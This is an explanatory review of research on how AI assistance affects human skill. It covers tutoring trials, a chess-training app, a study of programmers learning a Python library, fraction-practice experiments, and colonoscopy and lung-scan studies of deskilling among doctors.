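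Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant received final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Students with access also participated less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparison. The estimated grade loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

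These figures are weak evidence about hints, because the assistant gave direct answers by default. It also had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of the term, according to the researchers quoted in Bartanen (2026), *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on their own work.

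Bartanen, an education professor, also doubts that the assistant caused the drop, because only about 15 percent of the students who had it ever used it, and about 40 percent of those used it in only one session. The arithmetic supports this doubt. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and the same share of students used it in the same-course sections, those users would have had to lose nearly 2.5 standard deviations on average. A loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent.

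The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example if they took its presence on the course website to mean that they could use other chatbots. Differences between instructors are another possible cause, since there were so few that one or two strict markers could shift the average. An instructor who set fewer online quizzes would also lower recorded participation for a whole class. A final grade may also include homework done with AI, so it is a poor measure of unaided performance.

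*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results with a better measure of learning, mostly supervised exams on paper. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, and scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The Maryland results alone do not show that AI in university courses lowers achievement.

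### What explains the spread

Part of the difference in estimated effects between Tennessee and Sierra Leone could be chance, because the confidence interval for Sierra Leone is wide enough to include the Tennessee estimates. The two trials also used different tests. But the difference in use is much too large to be chance.

Khanmigo and Guided Learning both held back answers, so what they withheld cannot explain any difference between their results. None of the three trials compared a hint-giving tutor with an answer-giving version of the same tool. The Turkish experiment did, and students given hints performed better unaided than those given answers, but the hint-giving tutor also had better content.

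Whether pupils could avoid the AI seems more important. Adults supervised the sessions in Tennessee too, and the groups were small, but pupils could finish their exercises without writing to Khanmigo. In Sierra Leone, working with Gemini was the main activity of the lesson. At Maryland, students could choose whether to use the AI, and most never did.

All three trials compared everyone who had access with everyone who did not, so keen pupils choosing to use the tool cannot have inflated the results. A study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, lacks this safeguard (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Teachers in an Arizona district chose the maths problems, and half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two a week. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all, but they may simply have been more motivated. Teachers' control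 over the work may help explain why so many took part, since researchers in the field expect only about 5 percent of pupils to use such software as directed.

The teaching that pupils would otherwise have had also differed. In Tennessee, the control grades already had small-group teaching and, in most schools, practice software. In Sierra Leone, qualified teachers are scarce, and Google equates the gain there with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That implies that a typical year in those countries adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, so a new kind of lesson had more room to improve on the old one.

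Differences between the pupils may explain much of the remaining difference in results. In Sierra Leone, pupils gained 0.195 standard deviations more for each standard deviation of prior skill in mathematics. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations, close to the result for Tennessee's remedial pupils. Google suspects that low motivation and difficulty with reading or using computers held weaker pupils back. These pupils may also struggle most to reply when a tutor answers their question with another question.

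One remedy is to bring in the AI at a set point in the exercise, so that pupils don't have to decide to ask. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this in maths practice where pupils aimed for three correct answers in a row. The target alone did not improve later test scores. Scores were most encouraging when the researchers built AI help into the practice, but the gains were only marginally significant and were mainly on material pupils had already practised.

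## Help on request: chess students, programmers and fraction problems

A tutor that waits for questions can go largely unused, as Khanmigo did in Tennessee. If a tool gives full answers, people may instead ask too often. Several recent experiments let people ask for help whenever they wanted, then tested them without help. Some were also designed to change when people ask, how often, or what they ask for.

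### A button that revealed the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave chess club members a training app to use at home for twelve weeks. Glessmer reports 216 participants in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They earned $10 for taking part and could win bonuses of up to $150.

Students played against a program set to their level. At critical positions, the app alerted them without naming a move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed and explained what they had missed. Everyone got these tips, but a randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a way to continue (described on the researchers' project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*).

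After twelve weeks, students without the button had improved by 64 percent and students with it by 30 percent, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained when the researchers retested the students weeks later.

These gains are in unaided performance. Besides the training games, the app had test games, as well as quizzes in which students compared positions and answered questions about chess. The researchers' public summaries give the gains as percentages without the underlying scores, so readers can tell that one group improved about twice as much as the other, but not how much stronger either group became.

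During training, the help button made students look better than they were. Students who had it played better at first, and the others took most of the course to catch up. The button group also came to depend on it more, pressing it about five times a game in the first week and eleven times a game in the last, or once every three to four moves.

The students knew this was bad for them. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When the researchers asked the button group what kind of training they would choose in future, the most common answer, from 40 percent, was training with no tips. People who correctly judge how a button affects their learning and stick to their decision cannot be worse off for having it, so the researchers blame a failure of self-control. The app may have made self-control harder, because it ranked students on a leaderboard partly by performance.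 If training games counted toward the ranking, pressing the button brought an immediate reward, as copying an answer did for the Turkish pupils whose practice was graded.

### What the chess result can and cannot separate

Students with the button also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that using it made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, this would have reduced a 64 percent gain to about 49 percent. That drop of about 15 percentage points is less than half of the gap between the groups, so students with the button probably also learnt less from each game.

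The researchers attribute the loss to requests for help on positions that were hard for a student but within reach. Requests on trivial positions, or on ones that were far too hard, made little difference. Students chose which positions to ask for help on, so this part of the analysis is not randomised, but the result is consistent with the idea that an answer does most harm when it replaces a useful attempt.

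The two business schools give opposite advice based on this finding. INSEAD Knowledge recommends limiting AI help on problems within reach and allowing it freely on others. Knowledge at Wharton suggests giving help only on problems within reach, since help on others teaches little. Both can be right if INSEAD means answers and Wharton means alerts or hints. The button gave answers, so the data support only INSEAD's advice.

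It is also unclear how much of the harm came from letting students decide when to get help. The button group got all the help the other group got and more, and only they could see the best move before playing. An app that revealed moves unasked, as often as students pressed the button, might have done just as much damage, but the experiment didn't test this.

The chess study also had no randomised group without AI. It compared participants with other players who had no access to the app, and Glessmer reports that both groups of participants improved more than those players. But the participants had signed up for extra training and stood to gain money from it. The app also gave them games and quizzes, so the AI tips may not have caused the difference.

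Students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, which was the measure of motivation, lost less from having the help button, but they still lost something. Stronger players lost no less than beginners.

### Programmers learning a new library

The chess students were there to learn, whereas programmers at work usually want to finish a task and may learn something along the way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before.

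Half of the programmers had a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and would write a complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as possible. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, reports that programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way the difference is large. The effect size of 0.74 standard deviations would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI.

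The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The average may understate the time saved, though, because four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learnt. Losing this skill matters because people need it to check code that an AI has written.

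An earlier pilot with 20 people suggests that some of the help was harmless. AI users finished much faster because, as screen recordings showed, several people without AI were stuck on basic Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. For the main trial, Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints. The speed advantage mostly disappeared, but AI users still learned less, by a smaller margin. A designer might therefore let an assistant answer freely on matters the user is not trying to learn, though so small a pilot is only weak evidence for this.

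In two other pilots on the first recruitment site Shen and Tamkin used, 35 percent of people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did so after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another site and checked recordings. Any online experiment with a no-AI group runs the same risk.

The quiz came only minutes after the tasks. The trial also used a chat assistant, whereas programmers now often give whole tasks to AI agents. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, because even working out what to ask a chatbot takes some thought about the problem.

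### Ten minutes of help, then none

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 online participants. People in the AI group worked through fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

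| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided, after AI | Solved unaided, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but someone with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the remaining control group had fewer weak participants. The second experiment screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained significant.

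The difference in skipping was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), so the evidence that people give up more comes mainly from the reading experiment. In that experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

According to a critique excerpted below Glessmer's article, these participants had little reason to persist. They received around $3 regardless of their scores, and had just lost a tool that the researchers had encouraged them to use. Someone who stops trying can score badly without having lost any skill, so the drop in scores doesn't necessarily mean that participants became less skilled. If they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half of the drop in the second and third experiments.

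A later experiment with fractions found a smaller loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had practised with an AI assistant later solved 62 percent of problems alone, against 65 percent for people who had practised without one. The difference was not significant, but the margin of error includes a loss of six percentage points.

Some of the contrast may come from how the assistant behaved by default. It suggested how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when someone explicitly asked for it, which fewer than 40 percent of people ever did. In the second persistence experiment, 61 percent said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. People in the later experiment also knew from the start that they would take a test without AI.

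### Who chooses to ask for explanations

If asking AI for answers is what harms people's skills, they might protect those skills by asking better questions. Shen and Tamkin's trial appears to support this. They watched recordings of the AI users and sorted most of the users into six styles of AI use.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
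| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, roughly the same as programmers without AI. But participants chose these styles themselves, and a curious or capable programmer may both ask about concepts and score well. People who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were struggling to begin with.

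Using AI may have lowered the curious users' scores even though they did about as well as the no-AI group. That group includes some people who would have handed the work to AI if they could. Suppose that half of the group was like this and scored 50 percent on the quiz, while the more curious half scored 84 percent, for an average of 67. The curious AI users, at 69 percent, would then have lost 15 points by using AI. The trial cannot rule this out, and Anthropic says its analysis does not show that the styles of AI use caused the scores.

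The second persistence experiment contains a clearer sign of self-selection. The 37 people who had access to the AI but said they had not used it later solved 89 percent of problems alone, while the control group, who never had it, solved 77 percent. Both had practised without AI, so most of that 12-point difference must come from who they were. Self-selection may also help explain why people who said they used the AI for hints solved 76 percent, while those who used it for answers solved 65 percent. The researchers note that all groups had done about equally well on the opening test, but that test had only three easy problems, which were not enough to detect such differences between people.

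*Designing Against Deskilling* found that people who were less confident with fractions, or who enjoyed effortful thinking less, asked for full answers more often and did worse on the later test.

In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a chess website and found that stronger players sought AI feedback more often. Players in general were far more likely to seek feedback on their successes than on their failures, although feedback on failures was followed by better play and feedback on successes was followed by worse play. Because skilled people seek more help in some settings and less in others, a simple comparison of users and non-users could make AI look better than it is in one setting and worse than it is in another.

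### Making help costlier, later or less informative

An experimenter can get around self-selection by randomly varying the conditions for asking for help. Two experiments at the University of California, Irvine did this with puzzles in which people use written clues to put six objects in order. In both, participants practiced for 20 minutes between two unaided tests. The main measure of skill was the number of objects placed correctly per minute.

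*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied the price of help among 124 people solving puzzles. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help cost either 0.10 points (1.5 cents) or 0.18 points (2.7 cents) and revealed where one object belonged. People made an average of 6.67 requests at the lower price and 3.33 at the higher one.

Skill rose by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, by 1.66 with the more expensive help and by 1.32 with the cheaper help. We would expect this order if requests replace practice, but the evidence is weak, because the difference in requests and the difference in learning between cheaper help and no AI are significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but the cheaper-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle against 87 with the more expensive help and 92 without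 AI.

The share of time people worked before asking for help predicted how much they improved, while the number of requests did not once the researchers allowed for initial ability. For an average person, working alone for one more of the 20 minutes was associated with 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers on the final test. People chose how long to work alone, so self-selection may also explain this. If the link is causal, designers should focus more on delaying requests than on reducing their number.

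Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second delay before each hint or a limit on requests per session, but the chess experiment tested neither. In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, some students had to read for the first 10 of 25 minutes before they could use an AI tutor. Students with open access scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without AI, while students who had to wait scored only 0.13 above them, which was not a significant gain. The difference between open and delayed access was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the delay may not have done harm, but nothing suggests that it helped.

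The students with open access had not needed a forced wait, since they read for nearly six minutes on average before their first question and asked more as the session went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened, and Fischer and colleagues think confusion had built up during the wait. A tutor that explains a textbook also gives students less to copy than a button that reveals a chess move. A short pause before each answer is more precise than a single wait at the start and might still work.

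Judging by students' opinions, the delay was the better design. On average, they thought it best to read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor. The delayed group also enjoyed preparing for the test significantly more than students without AI did, while the open-access group's enjoyment was not significantly higher than that of students without AI.

Giving less information per request can also backfire. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, let 132 people ask for help at most once per puzzle. A request showed some people where one object went and showed others where three went. Seeing three improved people's performance during practice, and they later did about as well unaided as people who had no AI. Seeing one did not help during practice, and people did somewhat worse afterwards than the no-AI group (p = 0.08).

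This is not evidence against hints in general, because the program picked the object at random and sometimes revealed something the clues already stated. Unlike a teacher's hint, which points to the next step in the reasoning, a random piece of the answer can interrupt a student's reasoning without advancing it.

The fuller help affected stronger and weaker participants differently. People who began in the stronger half reached 4.82 objects per minute on the final test without AI and 5.19 with three objects revealed. People in the weaker half reached 3.36 without AI and 2.63 with three objects revealed. An average that shows no harm can therefore hide a loss among weaker participants. They asked for help more often and worked alone for less of the time, yet they were slightly more likely than stronger participants to say they had found a strategy.

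### Telling people what they have handed over

*Designing Against Deskilling* tested a points penalty for requesting results or answers, along with a different kind of remedy, in one experiment with 704 people. Under the penalty, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

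People facing this penalty used the assistant less, but they did not ask for significantly fewer full answers or do better on the later test. They seem to have asked for less guidance, even though it carried no penalty. They may have learnt from the scoring that using the assistant was bad, but not which uses were bad.

The other remedy was to give some people feedback after each practice problem. A short message described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. A chart placed their work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The message did not tell them to ask for less help, and the assistant still gave full answers on request.

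Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of solving a later problem alone by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Without the points penalty, full-answer requests fell from 18 to 13 percent of problems, and unaided scores rose from 62 to 67 percent. The no-AI group scored 65 percent, so feedback brought people back to about the level of ordinary practice.

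Both results are significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.026 and 0.030). The two-sided 95 percent interval for the gain in unaided performance runs from 0.98 to 2.33, which just includes 1, the value for no effect.

The feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. About 38 percent of people who received only feedback asked for at least one full answer, almost the same as among those who received neither remedy. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people with feedback. Those who received feedback did not become better at predicting their own test scores, so the messages may have given them a timely reminder more than they taught them to judge their own knowledge.

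The chess students pressed the button more each month even though they already knew it was bad for their learning. A message after every problem is harder to ignore than a general belief, but people in the fraction experiment saw it for only ten problems, and students might click past it by the third month of a course.

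## Marks on medical images: colonoscopy and lung scans

The chess app and the coding assistant gave help only on request, but AI in medical imaging usually marks what it finds without being asked. A doctor who comes to rely on the marks may miss a growth that later turns into cancer. Researchers have measured how such marks affect unaided performance in live colonoscopies and on still lung scans.

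In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancer over five to ten years. AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor then decides whether the box contains a real polyp and whether to remove it. The box is an alert without a recommendation, like the signal shown to chess players when a move was critical. But much of a colonoscopist's skill lies in spotting polyps, and the software does this for them.

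The usual measure of this skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each extra percentage point in this rate goes with a 3 percent lower risk of bowel cancer in the years after a colonoscopy. It also cites a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by about a fifth, mainly because doctors found more very small growths. The rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor, since older people and men have more adenomas.

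### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that installed this kind of AI in late 2021. The clinics were in a randomised trial that automatically turned the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

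Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

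On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, about three points higher than on days when it was off. But it was about three points lower than in the months before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided work of doctors who were also using it on other days.

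The researchers think the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working alone. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If they are right, the problem is lapsed attention more than forgetting. Three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget what a polyp looks like, and these doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI.

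The study had no comparison clinics that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that adjusting for age and sex does not capture.

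Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which each extra minute of clear view was associated with 1.49 times the odds of finding an adenoma. If the same held in Poland, inspecting for one minute less would have multiplied the odds by about 0.67 (1/1.49), a fall about as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. The doctors were not necessarily more rushed, since the extra patients filled slots that screening had left empty, but nobody can check this without the inspection times.

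The two clinics with the highest starting rates, 29.4 and 39.7 percent, had the largest falls, 8.4 and 12.1 points. This could happen without any loss of skill, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by an ordinary three months. More reassuringly, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. These are the larger or more abnormal ones, which are most likely to become cancer. They were too rare, though, for the study to rule out a modest fall in how many doctors found. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", a label for findings from a single study or from designs open to confounding.

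### Before, during and after AI in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics, in a study planned in advance. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Before the study, seven of the doctors had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, rather than an adenoma, which a laboratory has to confirm.

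| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while the AI was on. They appeared to keep part of this gain afterwards, mostly because the mix of doctors doing the examinations changed. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so doctors who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same after the AI as before it (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Experienced doctors showed no significant change in any phase.

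The difference between the Norwegian and Polish results could be due to chance. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That overlaps with the Polish interval, and a rough test of the difference gives p = 0.07. The lower end of the Norwegian interval would mean a fall from about 28 to 23 percent, so although Pedersen and colleagues found no loss, their results don't rule out a moderate one.

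The Polish study also tested doctors while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study tested them after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. This would fit a lapse of attention, because a doctor who knows that no box will appear has to start searching again. The Polish comparison is more relevant to a hospital that intends to keep its AI, because its doctors would have been using the AI regularly until it broke down.

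A Japanese study makes it less likely that alternating between colonoscopies with and without AI always harms doctors' skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises the study, in which 53 doctors did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates did not change significantly. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

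The results may also depend on what the researchers counted. The Polish doctors may have missed mostly tiny adenomas, which would fit the steady number of advanced ones. If so, the Norwegian count would not have picked up a similar fall, because it included only polyps of 5 millimetres or more. Together, the studies are weak evidence that marks make experienced doctors worse, but they do not rule it out.

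The worry for less experienced doctors is that they might fail to improve. On average, about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last. The study had no group that never had AI, so it can't show how much these doctors would have learnt in that time without it. They may not have learnt much, because an earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that trainees' detection rates stayed flat after their first 300 colonoscopies.

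### How many examinations it takes to notice a loss

A hospital might hope to catch deskilling by monitoring each doctor's detection rate, but the numbers make this difficult. Suppose that a doctor's true rate falls from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, as in Poland. The number of examinations needed in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, with a test at the 5 percent level, is roughly

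$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.203+0.174)}{0.06^2} \approx 820$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates before and after, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The Polish doctors averaged 42 unaided examinations each in the three months before AI. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to reach 820, and then another five years for the second period.

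With 100 examinations in each period, the same test would reliably detect only a fall to about 13 percent, less than half the doctor's earlier rate. Smaller changes are mostly noise. In Norway, one experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1 percent before AI to 28.5 percent afterwards, and another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 percent. Neither change is statistically significant, so a manager could easily be wrong to send the first doctor for retraining and congratulate the second.

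Pooling examinations across a department would provide a large enough sample if 20 doctors each had 41. The pooled results can show that unaided detection has fallen in the department, but not which doctors have declined. The hospital also needs examinations done without AI, and it has none if the AI is always on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. That is the right comparison, but it splits each doctor's examinations into two smaller groups.

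### Novices who learnt from marked lung scans

The Norwegian novices found more polyps with AI but did not keep the gain. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), novices who saw AI marks on lung scans later read scans better without them. The researchers ran two experiments at a large Chinese teaching hospital with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans and about 23 years old on average.

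All the trainees attended a one-hour lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute video workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. They then judged whether the suspicious nodule (a small lump in the lung) in each of 30 new scans was benign or malignant. Surgery and laboratory tests had confirmed the 15 malignant cases, and three years of follow-up had confirmed the 15 benign ones. The AI was right about 25 of the 30. When trainees had access to it, they saw a green outline around the nodule, the estimated probability of cancer and seven measurements, such as volume and density.

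The first experiment split 336 trainees into four groups of 84, which saw the AI's output during the workshop, during the 30 test scans, during both or during neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI on the test scans | Scans judged correctly | Cancers missed | Benign scans called cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 21% | 43% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 25% | 33% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 29% | 20% |
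| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 17% | 21% |

The first two rows show unaided performance. Trainees who had seen AI marks in the workshop scored 3.2 points higher than those who had not (interval 0.2 to 6.3). The gain is small, but it came from only ten cases.

Trainees who had AI only on the test scans were more accurate overall than the group without AI because they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed significantly more cancers. Trainees who had AI in both the workshop and the test missed no more cancers than the group without AI, and they were less likely than the test-only group to reject the AI's judgement when it was right. A short training period with the marks seems to have made trainees better at using them.

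The second experiment compared three groups of 80 trainees on the last 15 test scans, which all of them read without AI. The group that never had AI got 77.8 percent right. The second group saw AI marks only in the workshop, and these gave the nodule's outline and the probability of cancer but not the measurements. This group got 82.4 percent right, 4.7 points more than the group that never had AI (interval 0.7 to 8.6). The third group had no AI in the workshop but saw the full output on the first 15 test scans. It got 87.7 percent right on the last 15, 9.9 points more than the group that never had AI.

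He and colleagues also examined whether training with AI leads people to make the same mistakes, which matters when a hospital relies on second opinions. They simulated committees of three trainees from the same group, who decided each scan by majority vote. If each member is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

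For the group without AI in the first experiment, this comes to 75.6 percent. The simulated committees got 70.5 percent right, a shortfall of 5.1 points, because members tended to fail on the same scans. The shortfall was 6.4 points for trainees who had AI only in the workshop and 2.3 points for those who had it only on the test scans. The second experiment showed the same pattern, with shortfalls of 5.2 points for the group without AI, 5.8 for the group that saw location and probability in the workshop, and 2.6 for the group that had AI on the first 15 scans.

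Learning from the same ten marked examples may have given people similar blind spots, whereas those who used the AI while judging scans had their own reading to compare with it. The extra overlap was small, and committees of trainees who had AI only in the workshop were still more accurate than committees without AI, scoring 73.3 versus 70.5 percent in the first experiment and 86.1 versus 82.1 percent in the second.

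### Why seeing the answer taught them

These trainees saw the AI's full estimate and learnt from it, although in the nutrition experiments people learnt more from an explanation without a recommendation. He and colleagues argue that learning depends on seeing the evidence and the answer together. A novice looking at a lung scan does not know which of many grey shapes matters. The outline shows where to look and the probability shows how likely cancer is, so each scan becomes a labelled example from which the novice can learn what cancer looks like. By contrast, a chatbot that hands over finished code lets the user skip the reasoning that links the problem to the answer.

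In the workshop, the trainees watched an instructor with or without the AI, so its answer did not replace an attempt of their own. Those who had AI on the first 15 test scans could have copied its answers but mostly did not. They disagreed with it 76 percent of the time when it was wrong and 14 percent of the time when it was right. The first figure is imprecise because the AI got few scans wrong, but the contrast suggests that the trainees were studying the scans. They also had a financial incentive to do so, since the top 3 percent of performers won about $29 each.

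The choice of comparison group may explain the result as much as the information the AI displayed. Trainees without AI seem to have received no feedback on the test scans, so they could repeat a mistake 30 times without finding out. An AI that is right five times in six is a fairly good substitute for feedback. He and colleagues did not test an outline without a probability, so their results don't show whether holding back the probability would have taught trainees more. The results also don't show that an AI teaches better than an instructor who outlines each nodule and gives the confirmed diagnosis.

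The reason the Norwegian novices kept no gain is less clear. Learners can study a still scan for as long as they want, while a box in a colonoscopy appears on moving video and may arrive before the doctor has had time to look. The box also cannot teach a doctor to steer the camera to reveal polyps behind folds. The Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so they had less to learn about what a polyp looks like. The lung experiments measured learning over a short period, and some of that gain may also fade.

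### What patients lose when the AI is off

Withholding AI to protect skill can harm patients, a risk to others that rarely arises in a chess course. The best measure of what is lost without AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Sánchez summarises the full results, which came out in 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI.

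For every 100 women with breast cancer, screening without AI would find about seven fewer cases. That figure probably overstates the immediate harm. The trial counted a cancer as missed if it came to light between screenings. Per 10,000 women, screening with AI found 14 more cancers (64 against 50), but only about two fewer appeared between screenings (15.5 against 17.6), a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers must therefore have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Finding those early may save lives or lead to needless treatment, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

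In colonoscopy, the downside of AI advice seems to depend on the doctor. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted AI and fell slightly at sites without it. Doctors at the comparison sites did not use AI on other days, so the suspicion Budzyń and colleagues raised about earlier trials does not apply in the same way.

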